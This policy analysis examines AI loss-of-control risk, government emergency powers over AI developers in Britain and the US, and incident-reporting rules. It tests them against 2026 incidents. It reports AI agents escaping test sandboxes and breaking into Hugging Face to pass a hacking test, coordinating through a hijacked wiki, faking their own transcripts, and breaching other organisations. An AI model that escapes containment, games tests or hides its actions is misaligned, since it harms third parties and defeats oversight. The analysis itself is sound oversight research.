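Officials would have the best chance of containing a system early, when the evidence was weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products that people already use, and level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. A government that waited until level 4 to start preparing would be starting very late.

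### RAND's study of loss-of-control emergencies

In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues define loss of control more broadly than Gruetzemacher does, including any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Researchers have already found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves.

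Somani and colleagues find weaknesses at every stage of a response. Experts don't agree on which signs to watch for, and governments depend mostly on developers' own tests, although a model may behave differently in a test. There is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a system, especially if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

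Their recommendations follow the same stages:

- **Detection:** Governments and developers should agree on a definition and warning criteria, improve their tests, share information and track computing resources.
- **Escalation:** Developers should write procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them. Governments should consider compulsory incident reports and protect whistleblowers.
- **Containment:** Developers should prepare measures that are fast and flexible, and support research on better ones. Governments should help protect model weights from theft.

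Developers would have to do much of this work, so a government that wanted a higher r for loss of control might again need AI-specific law.

### Preparing for prevention to fail

Supporters of preparedness argue that even excellent prevention will sometimes fail. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that even prevention that is about 99 percent reliable could contain every failure. A short calculation shows why. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts, and people make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

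1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Mengesha thinks companies invest too little in responding to harm from AI because they would bear the costs while everyone would share the benefits. A cloud provider that paid for a standby team would protect thousands of organisations that had contributed nothing. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, which leaves them freer to bargain with regulators and competitors.

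Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised. He admits that some organisations could file impressive plans they had no intention of following, so regular drills would be essential.

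Mengesha argues that additional money or effort may do more good if it goes to response, because so little has gone there already. This supports spending more on response, but it does not show that response matters more than prevention. Mengesha says that investment in prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk.

Doubts about whether law can lower p would strengthen his case. Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts were not very optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. But they answered in January and February 2025, before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws and before the incidents of 2026, so they might answer differently now.

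### Models that nobody can recall

Supporters of prevention reply that responding after harm begins works badly when a model's weights are public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses those options, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

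This also limits what prevention duties can achieve, since they don't cover every developer. If an open model elsewhere soon matches a carefully controlled one, the controls have achieved only a delay.

Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones in 2026 range from about three to seven months. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of what a model could do to a well-protected company.

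Other measurements give a similar picture:

- On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at four months between January and late May.
- On cyber ability, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.
- On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models.

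The delay may be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter limits on their access to chips and the outputs of American models (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

A delay is worth much more if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 2 percent risk is spread evenly over two years, and that a rule halves the risk for the first six months, until an open model arrives and cancels the rule's effect. The rule alone reduces the expected loss only from 20 to 17.5. If defenders also use those six months to raise r from 0 to 0.5 for the remaining 18 months, the expected loss falls to 10. The rule would therefore need to come with a programme to repair software and protect essential services during those six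 months.

Emergency powers are similarly limited, because an order to a developer can't switch off copies of a model on private computers. The powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed for Britain would therefore work best against models that a company still controls.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face asked closed models for help when OpenAI's agents attacked it, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. It then used an open GLM model to defend itself, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. A ban on open models might therefore lower both p and r, unless the developers of closed models gave defenders reliable access.

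### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Nobody can yet reliably estimate r for any of these dangers. The RAND exercises tested how officials make decisions, but nobody had to find or stop a real system. Engineers could test this in a drill by letting a harmless agent copy itself across an isolated set of computers. A developer, a cloud provider and a government agency would then have to remove it without advance warning.

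The engineers should record how long the participants took to notice the agent, obtain an order and carry it out, and how many copies survived. They should check again after restoring normal service, in case a hidden copy has restarted. Investigators could look for the same measurements in the 2026 incidents.

To learn how much harm a shutdown does, hospitals and grid operators could measure how long they can work without a particular AI model or network and how long they need to restore it. For biological attacks, the most useful figures would be the time from first infection to detection and the time from detection to an effective treatment.

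Regulators also need evidence about p. They could count how often compulsory testing finds a dangerous ability and how often the developer fixes it before release. They can't get this from California's annual totals of reported incidents, because a problem that a company fixes in time may never count as an incident.

If participants in repeated drills removed every copy of a harmless test agent within hours, governments would have a good reason to spend more on response teams. But a hostile system would probably be harder to stop, so success in the drills would not prove that they could contain one. If participants couldn't remove even the test agent, governments should rely mainly on prevention for models that can copy themselves.

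## Whether existing emergency powers reach an AI developer

A team that could remove a runaway AI agent within hours would still need someone with the legal authority to send the team in. The organisers of a drill can settle who has that authority beforehand, but in a real crisis officials would have to find it in laws that mostly predate commercial AI agents.

An invented case makes those laws easier to compare. Suppose hospitals in several cities use an AI agent to schedule operations and order medicines. A foreign company runs the agent on its own servers abroad. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the agent starts cancelling operations and changing drug orders, and nobody knows why. Officials want three things:

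- the company's logs by 10 a.m., to find out what the agent has done and which hospitals it can reach;
- restricted access by 3 p.m., so that the agent can read hospital records but not change them;
- full suspension by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, if the company hasn't found the fault.

Each hospital could disconnect the agent on its own, but that wouldn't produce the logs or protect hospitals that hadn't yet noticed anything wrong. A cooperative company might do everything officials asked without an order. Legal powers matter if the company refuses, worries that its customers will sue, or doesn't respond.

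### Britain's power of last resort

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary law, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. Under the Act as passed, disruption of health services can count as an emergency if it threatens serious damage. Hospitals in several cities giving patients the wrong drugs would probably qualify, but a clinic losing its appointment diary for a morning would not. The event can occur outside the UK, so the fault could be on a foreign server.

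Ministers must also be satisfied that new rules are necessary to prevent, control or reduce the effects of the emergency, and that the need is urgent. They can still act when another law might already give them the power, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or they can't find out in time whether it applies. That would help in an AI case, where lawyers could easily spend a day arguing over whether medical device rules cover a scheduling agent. But if the company had already agreed to hand over its logs, an order to do so would be hard to justify as necessary.

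Each measure must then be proportionate to the problem. Limiting one agent to reading records would probably pass this test. Banning all the company's products would be harder to defend, especially if other hospitals were safely using them to examine X-rays.

Regulations that pass these tests can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, but they can't conscript people, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. They can allow a minister to give spoken orders. Once they were in force, the minister could order the company by phone to produce its logs, hospitals to disconnect the agent, and internet providers to block it.

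The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but the Prime Minister or another senior minister can make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage. The minister must attach a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the regulations meet the Act's tests and respect human rights. The Act allows all this to happen in an hour, but officials would struggle to draft sound regulations that quickly unless they had a text ready, so six hours is more plausible.

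Enforcement abroad is a bigger problem than speed. The maximum penalty for breaking the regulations is three months in prison or a magistrates' court fine, and a company with no staff or property in Britain could ignore both. Officials would have to rely on the hospitals, internet providers and data centres they can reach. They could probably cut the agent off from British hospitals by Monday afternoon, but they might never see the logs.

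The time limits are strict. If a minister made the regulations and presented them to Parliament on 1 March, they would lapse at the end of 7 March unless both Houses approved them, and at the end of 30 March even with approval. The minister could then make new regulations, which would again need approval. The two Houses could also amend or cancel the regulations at any time. If Parliament were on a break and not due back within five days, it would have to meet within that time.

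No government has used Part 2, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027 Call for Views* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) explains that ministers carefully considered using it during the coronavirus pandemic but decided they didn't need it. The government treats these powers as a last resort and tells planners not to assume they will be available.

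It prefers emergency laws written for particular sectors, such as energy and water. Parliament has already examined those powers, and the companies concerned know about them. But Britain had no such law for AI developers at the end of November 2026, so in the hospital case ministers might have to go straight to their last resort.

The Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended that the government review whether Part 2 could serve as a temporary framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passed a more specific law. That would suit the hospital case, in which officials need authority immediately and Parliament could debate something better within days. The government asked for views between July and October 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks, by late December.

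### American law for disasters and foreign threats

The Stafford Act is the main federal disaster law in the United States. A governor whose state can't cope usually asks the president for help, and the president can then declare an emergency and send money, staff and equipment. The definition of an emergency is broad enough to cover a hospital crisis caused by software. A "major disaster" declaration unlocks more aid but fits such a crisis less well, because the definition covers only natural catastrophes and fires, floods and explosions from any cause.

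Under either declaration, federal staff could help hospitals care for patients while their software was down. But the Act gives the president no general power to issue orders to private companies, so the president could not use it to make the developer hand over logs or stop the agent.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which underlies many American sanctions, is more useful because the developer is foreign. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then restrict dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest. In the hospital case, the president could bar American hospitals, cloud providers and payment companies from doing business with the developer.

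The president could sign such an order on Monday without a judge's approval. American firms that disobeyed would face heavy penalties, so suspension within a day is realistic even if the developer never replied. The order could allow some dealings and ban others, although few officials would know by 3 p.m. how to write one that let the agent read records but not change them.

The president is less certain to get the logs. The president can demand records of the transactions concerned, and a cloud provider in Virginia would have to comply. A developer that kept everything abroad could refuse, and it would have less reason to help once the president had cut it off from its American customers.

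IEEPA exempts information and informational materials, such as films and publications. In 2020, a federal judge relied on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A chatbot company could argue that the exemption also covers its model's answers. The argument would be weaker for an agent that cancels surgeries, because it changes hospital systems as well as supplying information.

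Officials have used the law against foreign software more slowly than the hospital case would require. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky under rules based on IEEPA, but allowed it to keep updating existing customers' software until late September. Hospitals would welcome that much time to replace a malfunctioning agent, but they couldn't leave it running in the meantime.

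A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades. Congress can vote to end one, but would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In Britain, an emergency order lasts for a much shorter time, and ministers would need Parliament's approval for it within about a week.

If the developer were based in California and the threat arose in the United States, IEEPA would be little help. Officials would have to look for a law that covers American companies.

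### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting order

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 covers American companies. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains that the president can require a company to put orders needed for national defence ahead of other work. Presidents have used the law to keep gas and electricity flowing to California's utilities, supply bottled water to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, and speed up baby formula production.

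In the hospital case, the president could order an American software company to serve the affected hospitals first while they rebuilt their systems. But a lawyer would have to stretch the Act's strongest powers to justify shutting down the faulty agent, because those powers are for getting goods and services to the people who need them.

Demands for information have a firmer basis. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Act to make AI companies report to the government. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later chose, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report:

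- their current and planned training runs;
- who held the model weights and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming.

In January 2024, Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that AI companies would begin submitting their safety test results to the government. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025.

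Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act allowed this. The information power exists mainly to help the government carry out the Act, for example by learning what industry could produce in a war. Critics doubted that it extended to safety tests of commercial chatbots. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which supports the order, because officials need information about a model to protect a power grid from it. The order was revoked before a court had settled the question.

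The order would have done little in the hospital case even if it had been lawful and still in force. Officials could learn from a quarterly report on training that a powerful model existed, but the report wouldn't contain Monday's logs. Such reports might have been more useful before the crisis, when officials could have used them to identify which companies had models worth watching and whom to call.

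*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general-purpose economic tool by continually expanding the meaning of national defence. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration planned to use the Act to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). If national defence can include cheaper petrol, it can probably include hospital software too, but companies will find it hard to predict what a president might order.

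### The threat and the order against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to allow unrestricted use. The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose.

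*Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts an article in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates two demands that Hegseth might have made. The government could have demanded the existing model without the contract's restrictions, and Rozenshtein considers the legality of that demand contested. It could also have gone further and ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University's policy centre, told AP that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

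Rozenshtein points out that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. But Biden had used the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use its main power to compel companies. Rozenshtein calls this an enormous escalation.

When Anthropic still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The dispute matters to anyone who wants broad emergency powers over AI for safety reasons, because a government could use the same powers to remove safeguards.

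The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, not the DPA. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, and it covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. The government was apparently concerned that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports Anthropic's complaint that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Kelley's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026)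 reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked for the model's return, partly because they needed to patch vulnerable networks.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). These commitments resemble the duties that an AI law might impose, but officials obtained them through a private bargain with one company.

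The June order was fast enough for the hospital case, but it wouldn't help American hospitals that depended on a foreign company's servers, because export controls restrict what leaves the United States or reaches foreign nationals inside it. If the developer were American and the hospitals British, the US government could cut the hospitals off in an evening without asking British ministers. A British emergency plan should therefore cover the sudden loss of access to a model that is working properly.

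### What a state governor could do

American governors also have emergency powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explained in October 2026 that many state statutes were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks but define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The hospital case would probably meet that definition. Once a governor declares an emergency, many of these laws let her suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

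A governor might therefore be able to have hospitals in her state disconnect the agent, and to suspend licensing rules so that those hospitals could borrow nurses from elsewhere. She might even be able to take over a data centre that was running the agent. She would have little power over servers abroad, and if the affected hospitals were in five states, the governor of each state would have to act.

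State legislatures may have emergency powers too. Thirty-five state constitutions contain versions of a Cold War provision for keeping government running during a disaster. Legislatures have rarely invoked it, so courts have not settled what events would trigger it or what a legislature could then do. An AI-driven attack that disabled the state government's own systems would be a stronger test of the provision than the hospital case, in which the government would still be working.

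The Cato Institute worries that fear of AI will tempt officials to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. It cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought this significantly or moderately likely. A governor who shared that fear could use a broad statute to impose sweeping rules on AI companies without the legislature's consent.

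Several states limited their governors' powers during or after the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits. The Cato Institute regrets that these reforms came only after governors had used the powers, which made them more partisan. It wants states to settle the rules for AI sooner:

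- **Trigger:** A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's unexamined internal warning would not be enough.
- **Approval:** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it.
- **Duration:** Even an approved declaration would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
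- **Scope:** Legislators would list the powers available in an AI incident and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

The limits on approval, duration and scope would barely hinder the response in the hospital case, because the orders would take effect immediately and the legislature would have two weeks to consider them. The trigger is a bigger problem, because an independent body could hardly investigate a foreign company's agent by 10 a.m., and the company's own warning might be the only early evidence. The institute says its reforms would leave governors free to respond in the first hours, but a strict requirement for findings might not. A state could let the governor use the available evidence to order that logs be preserved or the agent restricted, then require independent findings within a few days to keep the order in force.

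### How the laws compare in the hospital case

These are estimates for a foreign company that won't cooperate.

| Law | Who decides | Logs in one hour | Restriction in six hours | Suspension in one day | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Senior minister, or the King on ministers' advice | Unlikely | Possible, through British hospitals and networks | Likely, by the same route | 30 days; lapses sooner without Parliament's approval |
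| Stafford Act | President, usually at a governor's request | No | No | No | Not relevant, since it provides aid |
| IEEPA | President | Only from firms within American reach | Possible, but hard to draft | Likely, by banning American dealings | One year, renewable |
| Defense Production Act | President | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on the order |
| State emergency laws | Governor | Unlikely | Possible inside the state | Possible inside the state | Varies; 21 days in Pennsylvania without an extension |

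Officials in either country could probably disconnect the agent from hospitals by Tuesday morning, but they have no reliable way to get the logs within an hour. They would therefore have to disconnect it without knowing what it had done or whether it could return through another product. These laws also don't require a company to build a read-only mode beforehand, though the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might. In the EU, the Commission probably couldn't use its powers over model providers quickly enough to meet these deadlines.

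### Whether narrower powers would protect civil liberties

Civil libertarians have good reason to distrust a new emergency power over AI. People use AI models to write, organise and look for information, so a government that can switch one off can also silence its critics or punish a company it dislikes. Officials tend to keep powers they have grown used to. The fear is more than theoretical, since in the February dispute the government threatened a company over limits on surveillance and weapons.

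Supporters of new legislation can reply that governments already have broad powers and will use them in a crisis. British ministers could write almost any rule under Part 2, and an American president could cut off a foreign developer for a year. A law written in advance could allow only the three orders in the hospital case, limit each to a few days, and require officials to give the company their evidence. Such a law would have protected Anthropic better in June than an order with no published legal basis.

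The Cabinet Office's preference for sector-specific powers supports this reply, because Parliament can check before an emergency whether each power is proportionate. Companies can also prepare for orders they can foresee. For example, a developer that knew it might have to produce logs within an hour would store them where its night staff could find them.

But a narrow power may be used more often than a broad one. Ministers have not used Part 2 in more than 20 years, partly because its conditions are demanding. An order that restricted only one AI agent would be easier to justify, and officials might start issuing such orders for ordinary software faults. Legislators could discourage this by requiring a public report after every order and compensation when an order proved unjustified.

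Passing a narrow AI law leaves the broader laws in force, so an official who found the new safeguards inconvenient could use an older law instead. Anthropic's AEGIS draft addresses this by forbidding other federal agencies to block models. A complete ban on using the older powers would be risky if an incident didn't fit the new law's definitions. Legislators could instead require officials to use the AI law first and, if they then turned to a broader law, to explain to a court within days why the AI law wasn't enough.

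## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about each approach

Officials can't use an emergency power until they know that something has gone wrong and which company to call. Several incidents in 2026 tested whether governments find out in time. In each, AI agents broke into other people's computers or took over someone else's website, mostly while developers were training or testing the agents.

### Who knew, and when

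The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find a way to pass the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they had started leaving messages for one another. The incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

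Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light later. On 18 June, agents got into a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The authorities did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents used DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

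Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that those tests date back to April. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during testing, in May. LawAI reports that Google admitted this but doesn't mention when the company noticed or whom it told.

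| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When authorities heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; European Commission before 21 July announcement, from OpenAI | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | By mid-September |
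| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Weeks before 5 September | European Commission, by 7 September | From outside researchers first; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | European Commission, before 30 July announcement | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-September |

Outsiders noticed two of these incidents before the developer told anyone. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's staff got the alert that led them to the cause, and independent researchers found the wiki posts. Reporting deadlines usually start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor for incidents may have none to report. LawAI therefore wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

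In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The staff who dealt with it didn't realise what the agents were doing, and the hacking tests soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

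According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face. California doesn't require developers to report near misses of this kind, and it is unclear whether the EU does. A reporting requirement might have given officials several weeks' warning, but only if the team that saw the activity had understood its importance and told someone.

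### The attack and California's definition

Three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, but only California's was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the Hugging Face attack against that definition. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these.

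The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI could have disputed each of its conditions:

- **Deception:** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means, without trying to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke the deception:** The agents were taking a test, but it was meant to measure their hacking ability in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
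- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** The attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody, which is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

They wrote in July, and later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. According to LawAI, some agents successfully faked their own transcripts, which looks much more like hiding. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so the company would struggle to argue that the attack revealed no additional danger. It could still argue that breaking into a software company is very different from being able to kill 50 people.

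Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A court could disagree, but developers will probably follow the view of the office that receives the reports.

According to LawAI, it is also unclear from public data whether the internal model that led the attack had passed SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI says only that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. A company could therefore escape the duty because it used less computing to train a model, regardless of what the model later did.

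California lost little by not receiving a report. If the attack had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company made the attack public. The report would also have required less information than OpenAI's first public announcement contained. It needed only a date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description, and a note on whether the incident involved internal use.

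Arnold and Llerena raised harder questions that officials needed answered: how difficult the escape had been, whether similar incidents should have warned OpenAI, and how quickly it had told those affected. OpenAI answered some of them on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement, though SB 53 did not require it to.

The governor has since ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events even if they do no harm, such as the theft of unreleased model weights, a model's escape from its controls, or an autonomous cyberattack. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, regardless of how much computation it used to train them. The emergency office could compel records and testimony, add new categories of incident by regulation, and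 confidentially warn other developers with the same weakness.

LawAI's list is much easier to apply than the current test for deception, because engineers can usually establish whether an agent attacked another company but might disagree for weeks about whether it meant to deceive them. Under the list, the office would receive more reports, including some trivial ones, and would need staff who could identify the serious ones.

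### The attack and the EU's definition

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has a different flaw, which is that legislators wrote it for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

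LawAI finds that only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack. Even that is doubtful, because "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Read literally, the Act therefore did not require a report on the attack, which OpenAI had called unprecedented.

The Commission has tried to fix this through guidance. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a company or a court. But the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, and OpenAI has signed the Code, so OpenAI would be taking a risk by ignoring either document.

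LawAI reads a breach "related to the model" as including one the model itself causes, though a sceptic could read the phrase as covering only attacks on the model, such as someone stealing its weights. LawAI points out that the Commission's examples include a model copying out its own weights. The Code also requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious breach. LawAI's reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty better, which is to tell regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves, but no EU court has ruled on it.

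The EU's reporting rules contain no specific exception for tests, unlike California's deception category. LawAI points out that the Act requires adversarial testing, so a regulator would expect to hear about an accident during a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, presents a contrary view that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and that the reporting duty depends on market access.

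The EU's claim to a report on the attack may have depended on when OpenAI released one of the models involved. The internal model that led the attack was never meant for release, so on a narrow reading the Act didn't cover it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released that model to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's role. Acting alone, the internal model would have done most of the same damage, but the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

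### What Brussels was told

At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the company had until 25 July, so its first contact was well within the limit. The officials described briefings, with more information to follow, but didn't say whether either company had filed a formal report.

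The Commission confirmed that it had received a formal report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but refused to say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they disclosed it publicly. OpenAI had five days to report the takeover if it counted as a cybersecurity breach, or 15 days if it counted as serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied.

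In another incident in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public collection of software for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about the incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

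LawAI blames this uneven record at least partly on the unclear definition, and wants the Commission to state that attacks by models count. It also suggests rewarding companies that report. Aviation authorities offer a "safe harbour" that protects people from sanctions when they report problems, and the AI Office could offer companies a milder version by promising to treat those that report everything as acting in good faith.

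That would encourage early reports, but a full safe harbour could also let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. Regulators could avoid this by promising never to punish a company for reporting, while keeping the right to punish it if investigators later find that it failed to secure a test.

### Whether a reporting law changed what governments knew

Australia had no AI-specific reporting duty, and its government waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach. Reporting laws elsewhere might not have helped. Under California's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach unless it injured someone or met the disputed test for deception. Any report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento, which has no duty to tell the Australian government.

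A report under the EU's AI Act would have gone to Brussels. The Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements, but this would have been a slow way for Australia to learn that someone had entered its health portal. OpenAI promised in July to notify the owners of other services its agents had entered. A legal duty to warn victims directly would have helped Australia more than a duty to inform the developer's regulator.

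The 84 days also include the time OpenAI took to discover the breach. If the company found out in early September, it told Australia quickly but had monitored its agents badly. If it knew in June, a reporting deadline could have prevented most of the delay.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, while California's emergency office had no legal right to a report. The Commission found out about a day early at most, since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. Anthropic informed the Commission just before the EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The approaching date gave both companies a strong reason to cooperate.

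The EU's law made a greater difference later, when it let the AI Office demand more information than the companies had volunteered. Neither SB 53 nor Australia's crisis framework gave officials that power. The EU's AI-specific law therefore helped officials more with investigating incidents than with discovering them.

### What general law contributed

The first official report of the Hugging Face attack was an ordinary crime report. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Because general law lets victims report a crime without identifying the perpetrator, law enforcement learned of the attack before any AI regulator could have heard from OpenAI.

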